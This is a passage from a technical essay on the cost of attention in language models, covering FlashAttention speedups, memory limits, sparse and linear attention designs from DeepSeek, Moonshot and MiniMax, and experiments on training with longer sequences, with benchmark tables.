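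The assumption fits better for a large model with a newer kernel. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, training the 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs reached 41% utilisation at 8,192 tokens and 38% at 131,072, although attention's share of the operations rose from 4% to 40%. If Meta's count leaves out the masked half of attention, then at the longer length attention ran at about 34% utilisation and the rest at 41%. The 34% figure reflects time spent exchanging keys and values between GPUs, which the long sequences required, as well as the attention computation itself.

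### Memory sets a separate limit

An attention program that needs the whole score matrix at once cannot finish when the matrix does not fit on the GPU. It then has no running time to compare with FlashAttention's, so the speedup factor k cannot measure what kernels gained by no longer storing the matrix.

Reducing memory use from quadratic to linear also means that a GPU with twice the memory can hold a sequence twice as long, instead of only 1.41 times as long. This gain does not depend on speed, since Rabe and Staats's slower program already had most of it.

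In Dao and colleagues' benchmark on a 40 GB A100, FlashAttention used up to 20 times less memory than other exact methods. All the other methods except Linformer, which is approximate, ran out of memory before reaching 65,536 tokens.

How much extra context a model gains from not storing the score matrix depends on what else is in memory. Liu and colleagues found that on eight A100s, attention without a stored score matrix raised the longest training sequence for a 3-billion-parameter model from 4,000 tokens to 32,000. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the limit rose only from 2,000 to 4,000, though also processing the feed-forward layers in blocks raised it to 16,000. *How To Scale Your Model* notes that a single attention matrix is often small next to the weights and the saved results of other layers, especially when developers divide the work among many chips.

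Memory can still limit context length before training time does. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) reports that one 80 GB H100 could train Llama-3-8B on at most about 64,000 tokens, even with a batch size of one. By the cost model, a training step on a sequence of that length takes under 20 seconds at 40% utilisation. A faster kernel would have shortened the step without making room for more tokens, so the researchers used Ring Attention to split longer sequences across several GPUs.

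### The case that constant factors matter

People train and run models at particular lengths, with limited money and time. They can't work out from the growth rate of attention whether a job at 131,072 tokens takes 9 seconds or 16, or whether they can afford it.

Latency is the simplest example. For the 131,072-token Llama-3.1-8B prompt discussed earlier, FlashAttention-3 cuts the time for attention from 13 seconds to 6. If the other layers run as fast as FlashAttention-3, they add about 3 seconds, so the total falls from 16 seconds to 9. A user willing to wait 16 seconds could instead submit about 186,000 tokens, 42% more.

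Researchers also have to wait for their experiments. The research group Epoch AI quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that when models think for longer, "you get bottlenecked by wall-clock time". Some experiments can run in parallel, but researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. Cost can also keep a working system from users. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token context because it was too expensive to run.

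The runtime estimates support this argument when attention takes up most of the runtime. For Qwen3-30B-A3B at 131,072 tokens, doubling the speed of attention makes the forward pass 1.8 times as fast, so a team could run nearly twice as many experiments in a month. For Llama 3 405B at 8,192 tokens, the same speedup in attention would shorten the forward pass by only 2%.

Most pre-training is closer to the second case. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) estimates that developers use over 95% of pre-training tokens at sequence lengths of 8,192 tokens or less. Llama 3 was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens at a length of 8,192 and 800 billion in its long-context stage. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion at 4,096 and about 126 billion to extend its context. Qwen3 was trained on about 35 trillion at 4,096, then on hundreds of billions at 32,768.

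The Llama 3 team left long sequences to the end because the computation needed for attention grows quadratically with length. The model implies that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 131,072 tokens throughout would have taken about 60% more computation than at 8,192. With attention twice as fast, the extra time would have been about 31%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, computation would have risen 2.8-fold. *How To Scale Your Model* says this quadratic growth is "not actually a huge obstacle" to long-context training of large models, and 60% is far less than the 16-fold increase in length might suggest. But the main run already took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so few developers would accept another 60%, or even 31%, without good evidence that longer training sequences make a better model.

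### The case that growth rates matter more

A kernel's speedup is a one-time gain, but attention time per token doubles each time the sequence length doubles. In training, a twofold attention speedup therefore allows sequences twice as long with the same attention time per token. When the time to process a prompt is fixed, the same speedup increases the possible prompt length by a factor of less than √2 (about 1.41).

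Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing 30-fold per year, but growth has since slowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted a million tokens when Epoch AI made its estimate, and several prominent models released in 2026 have the same limit. At the estimated rate, a twofold speedup would cover ten weeks of growth at a fixed processing time per token, or about five weeks at a fixed time per prompt. The sevenfold speedup from FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200 took almost three years and would cover seven months of growth at a fixed processing time per token.

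Some of the uses Epoch AI has in mind need far more context. If an AI agent records its work as two screenshots per second, with 250 tokens each, a million tokens cover about half an hour, and eight months of work would take 10 billion. Going from a million tokens to 10 billion at the same cost per token would require attention to become 10,000 times as fast, but FlashAttention-4's forward pass on the B200 can become at most 1.4 times as fast.

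Several developers have changed their models' architecture to reach a million tokens of context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes Kimi K3, whose predecessor used full attention in every layer. Kimi K3 replaces full attention in most layers with a form of linear attention, whose computation per token does not grow with context length. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits a similar mix of layers with extending the model's usable context from 128,000 tokens to a million.

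An eightfold increase like Solar Open 2's would need a kernel eight times as fast to keep the time per token constant, which is also out of reach on current chips. The growth-rate argument is right about this. But a mixed architecture that keeps some full-attention layers still has a quadratic term. Fewer layers contribute to that term, which has the same effect in the cost model as a larger k.

Even removing the quadratic term altogether would leave long prompts slow to process. If attention took no time, the 8-billion-parameter model could process about 413,000 tokens in the time it now takes to process 131,072, still well short of a million. The other layers would then take all of the time, so processing a million tokens in the same time would require a smaller model or more hardware.

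## Sparse and linear attention compared with faster exact attention

Faster exact kernels can no longer save much time on current chips, so larger speedups have to come from doing less arithmetic. Sparse attention computes scores for only a selected subset of the query-key pairs. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a fixed-size state that summarises all earlier tokens. Both methods change the function the model computes, so they can change its answers.

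### Fewer operations without a speedup

Researchers had proposed many sparse and linear attention methods before FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues noted in 2022 that the operation counts of these methods grew linearly or almost linearly with sequence length, but that many were no faster in practice than standard attention. The methods' designers had focused on operation counts and largely ignored memory traffic.

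In benchmarks on an A100, exact FlashAttention was faster than every approximate method at up to 512 tokens. Some approximate methods overtook it between 512 and 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention therefore removed the reason to approximate at the lengths most people used at the time, but approximation was still useful for long texts.

Dao and colleagues also trained models on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The tasks include evaluating nested lists of operations, matching documents, and deciding whether a path connects two points in an image. The table gives training speed relative to a standard transformer, then accuracy in per cent.

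| Method | Speedup | Average | Pathfinder | Image | Retrieval | Text | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.0× | 59.3 | 72.7 | 42.3 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 36.0 |
| FlashAttention | 2.4× | 59.8 | 72.7 | 43.5 | 81.4 | 63.9 | 37.6 |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 2.8× | 59.6 | 73.3 | 43.6 | 81.3 | 63.0 | 37.0 |
| Linformer | 2.5× | 54.9 | 67.6 | 37.8 | 77.7 | 55.9 | 35.6 |
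| Linear Attention | 2.3× | 59.6 | 72.5 | 42.6 | 80.7 | 63.2 | 38.8 |
| Performer | 1.8× | 58.9 | 69.9 | 42.1 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 36.8 |
| Local Attention | 1.7× | 56.0 | 66.6 | 40.6 | 76.7 | 60.2 | 36.1 |
| Reformer | 1.3× | 57.6 | 69.4 | 39.6 | 78.5 | 63.8 | 36.5 |
| Smyrf | 1.7× | 57.9 | 70.5 | 39.6 | 79.0 | 64.1 | 36.1 |

The first two rows compute the same function, so the half-point gap between their averages is presumably noise from training. Linear Attention showed no loss beyond that noise, but it was also no faster than FlashAttention. Linformer was slightly faster but lost more than four points. Dao and colleagues warn that scores on this benchmark depend heavily on each model's tuning.

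Block-sparse FlashAttention uses the ordinary tiled algorithm but computes only the blocks of the score matrix that a mask lists. Its running time fell in proportion to the share of blocks it computed. A common choice for that share is 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens. The kernel then computes one block in 256 for a text of 65,536 tokens, and the total work grows as N√N. In the benchmarks, it was two to four times as fast as FlashAttention and faster than every other method at every length.

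But its mask was the same for every text. A fixed mask can leave out the passage an answer depends on, so most current sparse designs select which parts of the text to attend to based on content.

### Choosing 2,048 tokens with a cheap indexer

DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, without changing anything else in its architecture. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, each layer handles a new token t in three steps:

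1. A small extra component, the lightning indexer, scores every earlier token s. The score is Σ_j w_j max(0, q_j · k_s), a sum over the indexer's heads. Each head has its own query q_j and weight w_j, both computed from token t, and all heads share one key k_s per earlier token.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. It computes ordinary softmax attention over those tokens.

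At 131,072 tokens, the third step covers one earlier token in 64.

DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, for 2.1 billion tokens, while the model still used full attention. The indexer learned to match the model's attention weights, summed over all heads and normalised. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 944 billion tokens so that the other parts could adapt to it.

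The experimental release of the sparse model scored about the same as V3.1-Terminus on standard benchmarks and in blind votes by users. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, it scored four points higher. The sparse model was trained on an extra 944 billion tokens, so the comparison is not quite even, but it shows no sign of a large loss of quality.

### Keeping full attention in a quarter of the layers

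A hybrid model uses full attention in some layers and a method that needs less computation in the others. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid from Moonshot AI with three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention.

Each head of a linear layer stores a d by d matrix, S, in place of a growing list of keys and values. For a new token with query q, key k and value v, the layer does the following:

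1. It multiplies each row of S by a decay factor between 0 and 1, so that old information fades.
2. It looks up what S currently holds for this key: v_old = Sᵀk.
3. It adds βk(v − v_old)ᵀ to S, where β sets the strength of the correction.
4. It outputs Sᵀq.

Suppose k has length 1, β is 1, and the lookup returns 10 where the new value is 14. The layer writes the difference, 4, so a second lookup with the same key returns 14. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model with the same 3:1 mix, explains that an older method, Gated DeltaNet, had one decay factor for the whole head. A separate factor for each row lets the model forget more selectively. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, this change raised scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by 5 points.

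With d = 128, S holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Everything the head retains has to fit in that space, however long the text is. According to research reviewed in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), this is why models with only linear layers still trail transformers at finding details in long texts. Adding a few full-attention layers restores most of that ability. The ratio of linear to full-attention layers mainly affects recall and has little effect on how well the model predicts text on average, so a hybrid can have a good training loss and still be poor at retrieval.

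Zhang and colleagues trained a 48-billion-parameter hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe, and the hybrid did better on every task they evaluated. A chart in the Chinese version of their paper, *Kimi Linear* (2026), shows that the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro with 4,000 tokens of context, while full attention scored 47.2. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 84.3 on RULER and ran 3.98 times as fast as full attention, according to Moonshot AI's project page for *Kimi Linear*. At a million tokens, it generated each output token 6.3 times as fast. The speedup can exceed fourfold because the cache also shrinks by up to 75%, which leaves room to serve more conversations at once.

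### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built a hybrid before Moonshot did and then abandoned it. MiniMax-Text-01 mixed linear and full attention, but MiniMax-M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax's head of pre-training gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (Sun).

The main one was that it is hard to measure what a model loses when it uses an attention method that needs less computation. On the standard benchmarks of the time, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but could not tell whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses remained.

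The software was also immature. Linear attention was often memory-bound even in training, and it was more sensitive to low numerical precision. It also needed new ways to reuse the cache between requests and to support speculative decoding, in which a model checks several drafted tokens at once. Sun wrote that linear attention in theory needs less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but these problems made that saving hard to achieve.

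MiniMax had also tried a hybrid in which some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results after further pre-training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
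| RULER, finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several lookups at once, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating from English with a grammar book in the context | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A developer who looked only at the first three rows would have found no loss at all.

Sliding windows have worked better for other developers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once each head had a learned option to give little or no attention to any token. Sun attributes M2's trouble to a different cause, MiniMax's conversion of a model already trained with full attention. The heads that look things up across the whole text had formed early in that training, and later training could hardly change them.

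Many readers took Sun's post to mean that efficient attention had failed. Scholak (2025) objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this, and Sun did write in the post, "We are always working on it". By June 2026, MiniMax had released M3, which uses sparse attention.

### Selecting whole blocks, with the old loop order

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes M3's method. In the paper's test model, 64 query heads are split into four groups of 16, and each group shares one key-value head. Each group also has one small index query, which it compares with index keys shared by all four groups. The layer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. Each group then reads the 16 best blocks, always including the current one, for a total of 2,048 tokens. The layer can select blocks without computing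 exponentials because softmax does not change the order of the scores.

Attention over the selected blocks uses FlashAttention with a different loop order. FlashAttention-2 moved the queries to the outer loop, which works well when neighbouring queries need the same keys. Here, blocks are selected separately for each query, so keeping the queries in the outer loop would limit the kernel to about 16 operations per byte, one for each query head in the group.

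Lai and colleagues therefore returned to the loop order of the 2022 FlashAttention, with keys in the outer loop. The kernel loads a block of keys and values, gathers the queries that selected it, and packs eight of them, with 16 heads each, into a tile of 128 rows. This raises the arithmetic intensity to about 85 operations per byte. Different processors now produce the 16 partial outputs of each query, so a second kernel merges them by the same rule as Flash-Decoding. The scheduler also splits the work for popular blocks, because nearly every query selects the first block of the text and one processor would otherwise have to handle all those queries.

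At a million tokens, the method needs 28.4 times fewer operations than full attention. On an H800, a version of the H100, prefill was 14.2 times as fast and decode was 7.6 times as fast. These speedups are smaller than the reduction in operations partly because building the index, sorting queries and reading scattered memory take time.

Lai and colleagues compared three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention, one used sparse attention from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The last two rows come from training the converted model further on long texts.

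| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 72.0 | | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128,000 tokens | 46.5 | | 45.9 |

The converted model stayed accurate at 128,000 tokens, where the converted sliding-window model had failed. One likely reason is that it can still select any distant block, while a sliding window permanently excludes them. But the largest speedups are at a million tokens, eight times the longest text in these accuracy tests. Sun's warning also applies, since the tests are the same kind of benchmarks that failed to reveal the flaws in MiniMax's first hybrid.

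MiniMax reports that the finished M3 is 9 times faster than M2 at prefill and 15 times faster at decode at a million tokens. The two models differ in size and design, so the attention method may not account for all of the speedup.

### Are these methods subquadratic?

People often describe these designs as subquadratic. Sceptics reply that the versions in real use are still quadratic, only with a smaller constant factor, and that the truly subquadratic versions do worse on benchmarks.

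A quarter of Kimi Linear's layers still compare every pair of tokens, so at very long lengths it does at least a quarter of the attention arithmetic of a model that uses full attention in every layer.

In DeepSeek's design, the work of attention grows linearly with the length of the text, but the indexer still scores every earlier token. By a rough estimate, the indexer needs one-eighth as much compute as full attention, because three differences each halve it: its heads have half as many numbers in total, it has keys but no values, and it uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

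The estimate is about right for prefill. The indexer has 64 heads with 128 numbers each, so scoring one pair of tokens takes 8,192 multiplications. In full attention, each of the model's 128 heads needs 192 multiplications for the score (128 plus 64 for the numbers that encode position) and 128 for the value, for a total of 40,960. The ratio is 5, or 10 if the indexer's 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast. *IndexCache* (2026) likewise describes the indexer as taking an order of magnitude less computation.

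DeepSeek's own cost curves show the price of processing one token at each position in the text. The slope of each curve reflects only the part of the price that grows with length. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the slope is about 8 times smaller than in the previous model for prompt tokens and about 20 times smaller for output tokens. The total cost of a token at position 128,000 fell less, by factors of about 3.5 and 9 respectively, because it includes the work that sparse attention leaves unchanged.

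The saving from MiniMax's method has a ceiling for the same reason. Lai and colleagues' formula for the operation count contains an N² term for the indexer, and the reported 28.4-fold saving is consistent with an index key of 128 numbers. With a key of that size, the saving rises towards a limit of 32-fold as the text grows. At a million tokens, the indexer already accounts for 89% of the remaining operations.

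Newer designs reduce the constant again. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* explains that in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 of the layers with a compressed cache use an indexer that picks 512 entries, and the other 20 read their whole cache. Both the list that the indexer scans and the compressed cache still grow with the text. Moonshot has combined linear and sparse attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 had 69 linear layers and 24 with full attention, and K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaced those 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention. If the indexer saves a factor of 10 there too, the quadratic part is about 40 times smaller than in a model with full attention in every layer.

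The sceptics are right about the growth rate, but a constant-factor gain of 10 or 40 is substantial compared with the factor of 1.4 that a perfect kernel would add at most. In the previous section's model, a tenfold cut in attention time allows roughly ten times the context at the same time per token.

Sparse attention speeds up a whole model less than it speeds up the attention layers. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) timed a sparse method against FlashAttention-3 on prompts of 512,000 tokens. Prefill became about 4 times as fast in the full-attention layers, but only 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast in the models as a whole. The paper also compared sparse attention with using a smaller model, which is another way to save time. A sparse model with 4 billion parameters took about as long to process the prompt as an exact-attention model with 2 billion,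 and it scored higher on the long-context tests.

### Searching clusters of keys

Another reply to the sceptics is that nothing forces an indexer to score every token. Most attention weights are close to zero, so finding the large ones resembles a search engine's task of finding the stored vectors closest to a query. Search engines do this without comparing the query with every vector. (The lower bounds discussed earlier do not forbid this, because such a search may miss some tokens.)

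Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Sparse Attention*, applied this idea to texts of up to 10 million tokens. At that length, they found, the indexer takes 98% of the prefill time of a conventional sparse layer. Their method works as follows:

1. It shortens each key to 64 numbers and adds up every four neighbouring keys.
2. Within each stretch of 512 tokens, it groups similar keys into clusters of about eight and stores the average direction of each cluster.
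3. A new query scores the clusters and takes tokens from the best ones until it has about 4,000.
4. The layer computes exact attention over these tokens, the 512 most recent ones and the first four. An existing kernel such as FlashAttention-3 can do this by reading the list of selected positions as if it were a page table.

At 10 million tokens, prefill in one attention layer of Qwen-3.8-27B was 72.4 times as fast as with full attention, and decode was 42.5 times as fast. The prefill figure covers only the last 32,768 tokens of the prompt, where full attention is slowest, so the speedup over the whole prompt is smaller.

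This result comes from the simple version of the method, in which each query scores every cluster. With about one cluster for every eight tokens, the work still grows quadratically, so the result does not yet refute the sceptics. A second version arranges the clusters in a tree and follows only the most promising branches, so the work grows as N log N. Kubicek and colleagues expect the tree version to overtake the simple one in prefill only beyond 10 million tokens.

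The tree also lowers accuracy in one of the two models tested. At 10 million tokens, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 55.8 on RULER with the tree and 66.8 with the simple search. Qwen-3.8-27B did about as well with either. With the simple search, it stayed within 5 points of full attention up to a million tokens, and at 10 million it scored 63.9 against full attention's 59.9. That lead may not mean much, because 10 million tokens is far beyond the model's advertised limit and the test had only 20 prompts per task.

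Kubicek and colleagues also trained small models of about 500 million parameters from scratch. At 128,000 tokens, their method had the same loss as full attention and scored 32.2 on RULER, compared with 34.7 for full attention. Two block-selecting methods scored 19.2 and 14.6. The long-context stage of training was 1.24 times as fast with their method as with full attention. At shorter lengths, choosing the keys took more time than it saved.

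None of this makes the KV cache smaller, since any token might be selected later. As with other sparse methods, the whole model speeds up much less than a single layer. The table shows how long Qwen-3.8-27B took to produce its first output token on eight GPUs with the simple search.

| GPUs | Prompt (tokens) | Full attention | Latent Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 512,000 | 21.7 s | 21.1 s |
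| H200 | 1 million | 65.3 s | 43.2 s |
| H200 | 10 million | 4,582 s | 498 s |
| B300 | 512,000 | 10.6 s | 15.6 s |
| B300 | 1 million | 31.6 s | 32.9 s |
| B300 | 10 million | 2,172 s | 379 s |

On the B300s, full attention was still faster at a million tokens. The two sets of servers also divided the work differently, so the newer chip may not be the only reason for the difference. In 2022, approximate methods overtook FlashAttention at 1,024 tokens or fewer. In this comparison, the crossover comes at about half a million tokens on one system and just over a million on the other, partly because most of this model's layers do not use full attention.

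## What training on longer sequences has been shown to improve

Experiments since 2022 show that training on longer sequences helps models use long inputs, and a faster kernel makes this training cheaper. The size of the benefit depends on the model's position encoding, architecture and training data. Developers use the full sequence length for only a small part of training.

### The 2022 experiments

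At equal sequence length, as noted earlier, GPT-2 reached the same perplexity with FlashAttention as with older programs, so the kernel alone did not make the model better. The validation curve also nearly coincided with that of Hugging Face's program throughout training. Dao and colleagues then used some of the time saved to train GPT-2 small on longer sequences:

| Program | Sequence length (tokens) | Perplexity | Training time |
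|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,024 | 18.2 | 4.7 days |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 18.2 | 2.7 days |
| FlashAttention | 2,048 | 17.6 | 3.0 days |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 17.5 | 3.6 days |

Training with FlashAttention at 4,096 tokens was still 1.3 times as fast as training with Megatron-LM at 1,024. A perplexity of 18.2 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 18.2 equally likely ones. Perplexity fell 4%, to 17.5, and nearly all of that improvement came from the first doubling, from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens.

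This was not a comparison at equal cost, because the 4,096-token run took a third more GPU time than the 1,024-token run with the same kernel. Nobody tested whether another 0.9 days of training at 1,024 tokens would have lowered perplexity as much. (Dao and colleagues list the same batch of 512 sequences and the same 400,000 steps for every model, which would mean four times as many tokens in the longest run. But eight A100s would need about 3.8 days for that many tokens even at peak speed, so the runs probably used similar numbers of tokens.)

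The models trained on longer sequences probably also had more preceding text available during the test. If Dao and colleagues evaluated each model at its own training length, as is usual, the average prediction drew on about 2,048 earlier tokens in the model with the longest training length and 512 in the one with the shortest. The extra text would lower perplexity even if the model trained on longer sequences were no better at using any given text.

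The same question arises in the FlashAttention paper's second experiment, on classifying long documents. The experiment extends RoBERTa, an older language model that accepts 512 tokens, by repeating its position vectors. The MIMIC-III dataset contains discharge summaries from intensive care. The ECtHR dataset contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model has to name the articles of the Convention at issue. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

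| Sequence length (tokens) | F1 on MIMIC-III | F1 on ECtHR |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 52.8 | 72.2 |
| 1,024 | 50.7 | 74.3 |
| 2,048 | 51.7 | 77.1 |
| 4,096 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| 8,192 | 56.4 | 80.7 |
| 16,384 | 57.1 | 79.2 |

The abstract's figure of 6.4 points is the average of the gains at each dataset's best length, 4.3 and 8.5 points. Scores did not rise steadily with length. On MIMIC-III, doubling the length to 1,024 tokens lowered the score by 2.1 points, and the score did not exceed its 512-token level until the length reached 4,096. On ECtHR, the score fell by 1.5 points at the last doubling. Dao and colleagues suggest that specialised medical text may be more sensitive to a change in document length, but they did not test this.

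The average document has 2,395 tokens in MIMIC-III and 2,197 in ECtHR, so a model limited to 512 tokens sees less than a quarter of it. The simplest explanation for the gains is that a model classifies a document more easily when it sees more of the text. The experiment cannot separate this practical benefit of longer inputs from any benefit of training on longer sequences.

The third experiment used Path-X, a task in which the model decides whether a path connects two points in an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel is one token, so the input has 16,384 tokens. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or scored no better than chance, which is 50%. With FlashAttention, a transformer that had first trained on smaller images reached 61.4%. On Path-256, which has 65,536 tokens but relatively shorter paths, the block-sparse version reached 63.1%.

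These were the first transformers to beat chance on the two tasks, but S4, a state-space model that Gu, Goel and Ré introduced in 2021, had already scored much higher on Path-X, at 88%. A state-space model carries a fixed-size summary along the sequence instead of comparing every pair of tokens. With FlashAttention, a transformer could process the whole image but was still far from solving the task.

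### Changing how the model encodes positions

Later studies extended the context of much larger models, usually by continuing to train a finished short-context model on longer sequences. They found that the longer sequences help little unless the developer also changes how the model represents positions.

The attention formula doesn't account for word order, so a transformer must encode it separately. Most language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations' effect on an attention score therefore depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Pair i turns by b^(−2i/d) radians per token, where i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1 and the base b was originally 10,000.

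With d = 128 and a base of 10,000, RoPE's slowest pair of dimensions rotates by 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens and by 217 degrees over 32,768. Training on 4,096-token sequences therefore leaves out most of the angles this pair reaches over 32,768 tokens. Raising the base to 500,000 reduces the pair's rotation over 32,768 tokens to less than 5 degrees. The higher base also weakens RoPE's tendency to lower the attention scores of distant tokens.

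Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, tested a larger RoPE base on Llama 2, which Meta had trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. With the original base, the model could not attend effectively beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long sequences. They trained four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, each on 80 billion tokens in sequences of 32,768. Only the version with standard RoPE and a base of 500,000 could return the first sentence of a text at the full length. On long passages from books, the version with the original base had a perplexity less than 4% higher than that version's, so the failure would have been hard to detect from perplexity alone.

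More recent models show the same dependence:

- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an extension from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. With an unchanged base, the model's RULER score collapsed beyond 32,000 tokens. The best method was YaRN, which slows the slow rotations more than the fast ones, applied only to the layers with full attention.
- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) likewise found that the model used long inputs substantially worse with a base of 10,000 and no YaRN. The final recipe has a base of 8 million.
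- *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that removing RoPE altogether during the extension gave better results than YaRN at the longest lengths. That model has linear layers that keep track of order in their own way, so the result may not apply to ordinary transformers.

### Short sequences first, long ones later

A faster kernel could be valuable from the first step of training if long sequences improved a model throughout. To test whether they do, Xiong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. One used sequences of 32,768 tokens throughout, and the others started at 4,096 and switched later. The first four scores measure how well the models answer questions about long texts or summarise them, and higher is better. For perplexity, lower is better.

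| Part of training at 4,096 tokens | Operations | NarrativeQA | Qasper | QuALITY | QMSum | Perplexity on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 × 10²² | 18.5 | 28.6 | 37.9 | 11.5 | 6.52 |
| First 20% | 3.41 × 10²² | 20.0 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 12.1 | 6.46 |
| First 40% | 3.03 × 10²² | 20.1 | 27.0 | 37.4 | 12.4 | 6.46 |
| First 80% | 2.27 × 10²² | 18.5 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 11.0 | 6.49 |

The model that trained on long sequences only for the last fifth of training did about as well as the one that used them throughout, with 40% fewer operations. The exception is Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, where the score fell steadily as the share of training on long sequences shrank. The operation counts seem to include the masked half of the score matrix. Without it, the saving would be about 27%, so there is still good reason to start with short sequences even when the kernel skips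 masked blocks.

A much smaller increase in length may be worth the cost. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (*Cracks in the Foundation*, 2026) trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended each one with 10 billion tokens at a length of about 64,000. Models that started at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 scored 1 to 2 points lower on HELMET, a varied set of long-context tasks, with inputs of 32,000 tokens. By the cost model from the section on affordable context, the longer sequences raise the cost of the main training run by about 7%, or about 4% if attention is twice as fast.

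Training on longer sequences does not always produce a better model, even when the extra computation is ignored. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books, in sequences of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Models of the same size took the same number of training steps. On short inputs, scores for language understanding and for answering questions from memory peaked at a training length of around 2,048 tokens, and text prediction was best at around 8,192.

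Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model with plenty of relevant text in its context needs to store less of that information in its weights. In a control experiment that kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the early gains and the later losses disappeared. The runs with longer sequences also used more computation, so they would have compared even less favourably at equal computation. The models were small, and because the tests contained no long inputs, the results cover only the side effects of long training sequences on other abilities.

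### More length or more tokens?

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, came closest to testing what longer sequences add to a model that already handles long inputs. They trained Llama-3-8B on 20 billion tokens in sequences of 65,536 tokens, then on another 4 billion, either at the same length or in sequences of up to 524,288. All the scores below are for inputs of 65,536 tokens.

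| Training | Finding a stored value | Answering from retrieved passages | Re-ranking search results | Learning from examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens at 65,536 | 96.5 | 52.7 | 22.8 | 70.6 | 60.7 |
| 4 billion more at 65,536 | 95.0 | 56.4 | 28.0 | 78.8 | 64.6 |
| 4 billion more at up to 524,288 | 98.5 | 56.9 | 32.9 | 79.2 | 66.9 |

Training on longer sequences improved results on all four tasks, although the test inputs were no longer than before. Gao and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model can learn to connect tokens a certain distance apart only from examples at that distance. Eight texts of 65,536 tokens contain only eight pairs of tokens that span a full text, while a single text of the same total length, 524,288 tokens, contains 458,753 pairs that far apart. Real models generalise between distances, so this comparison exaggerates the advantage.

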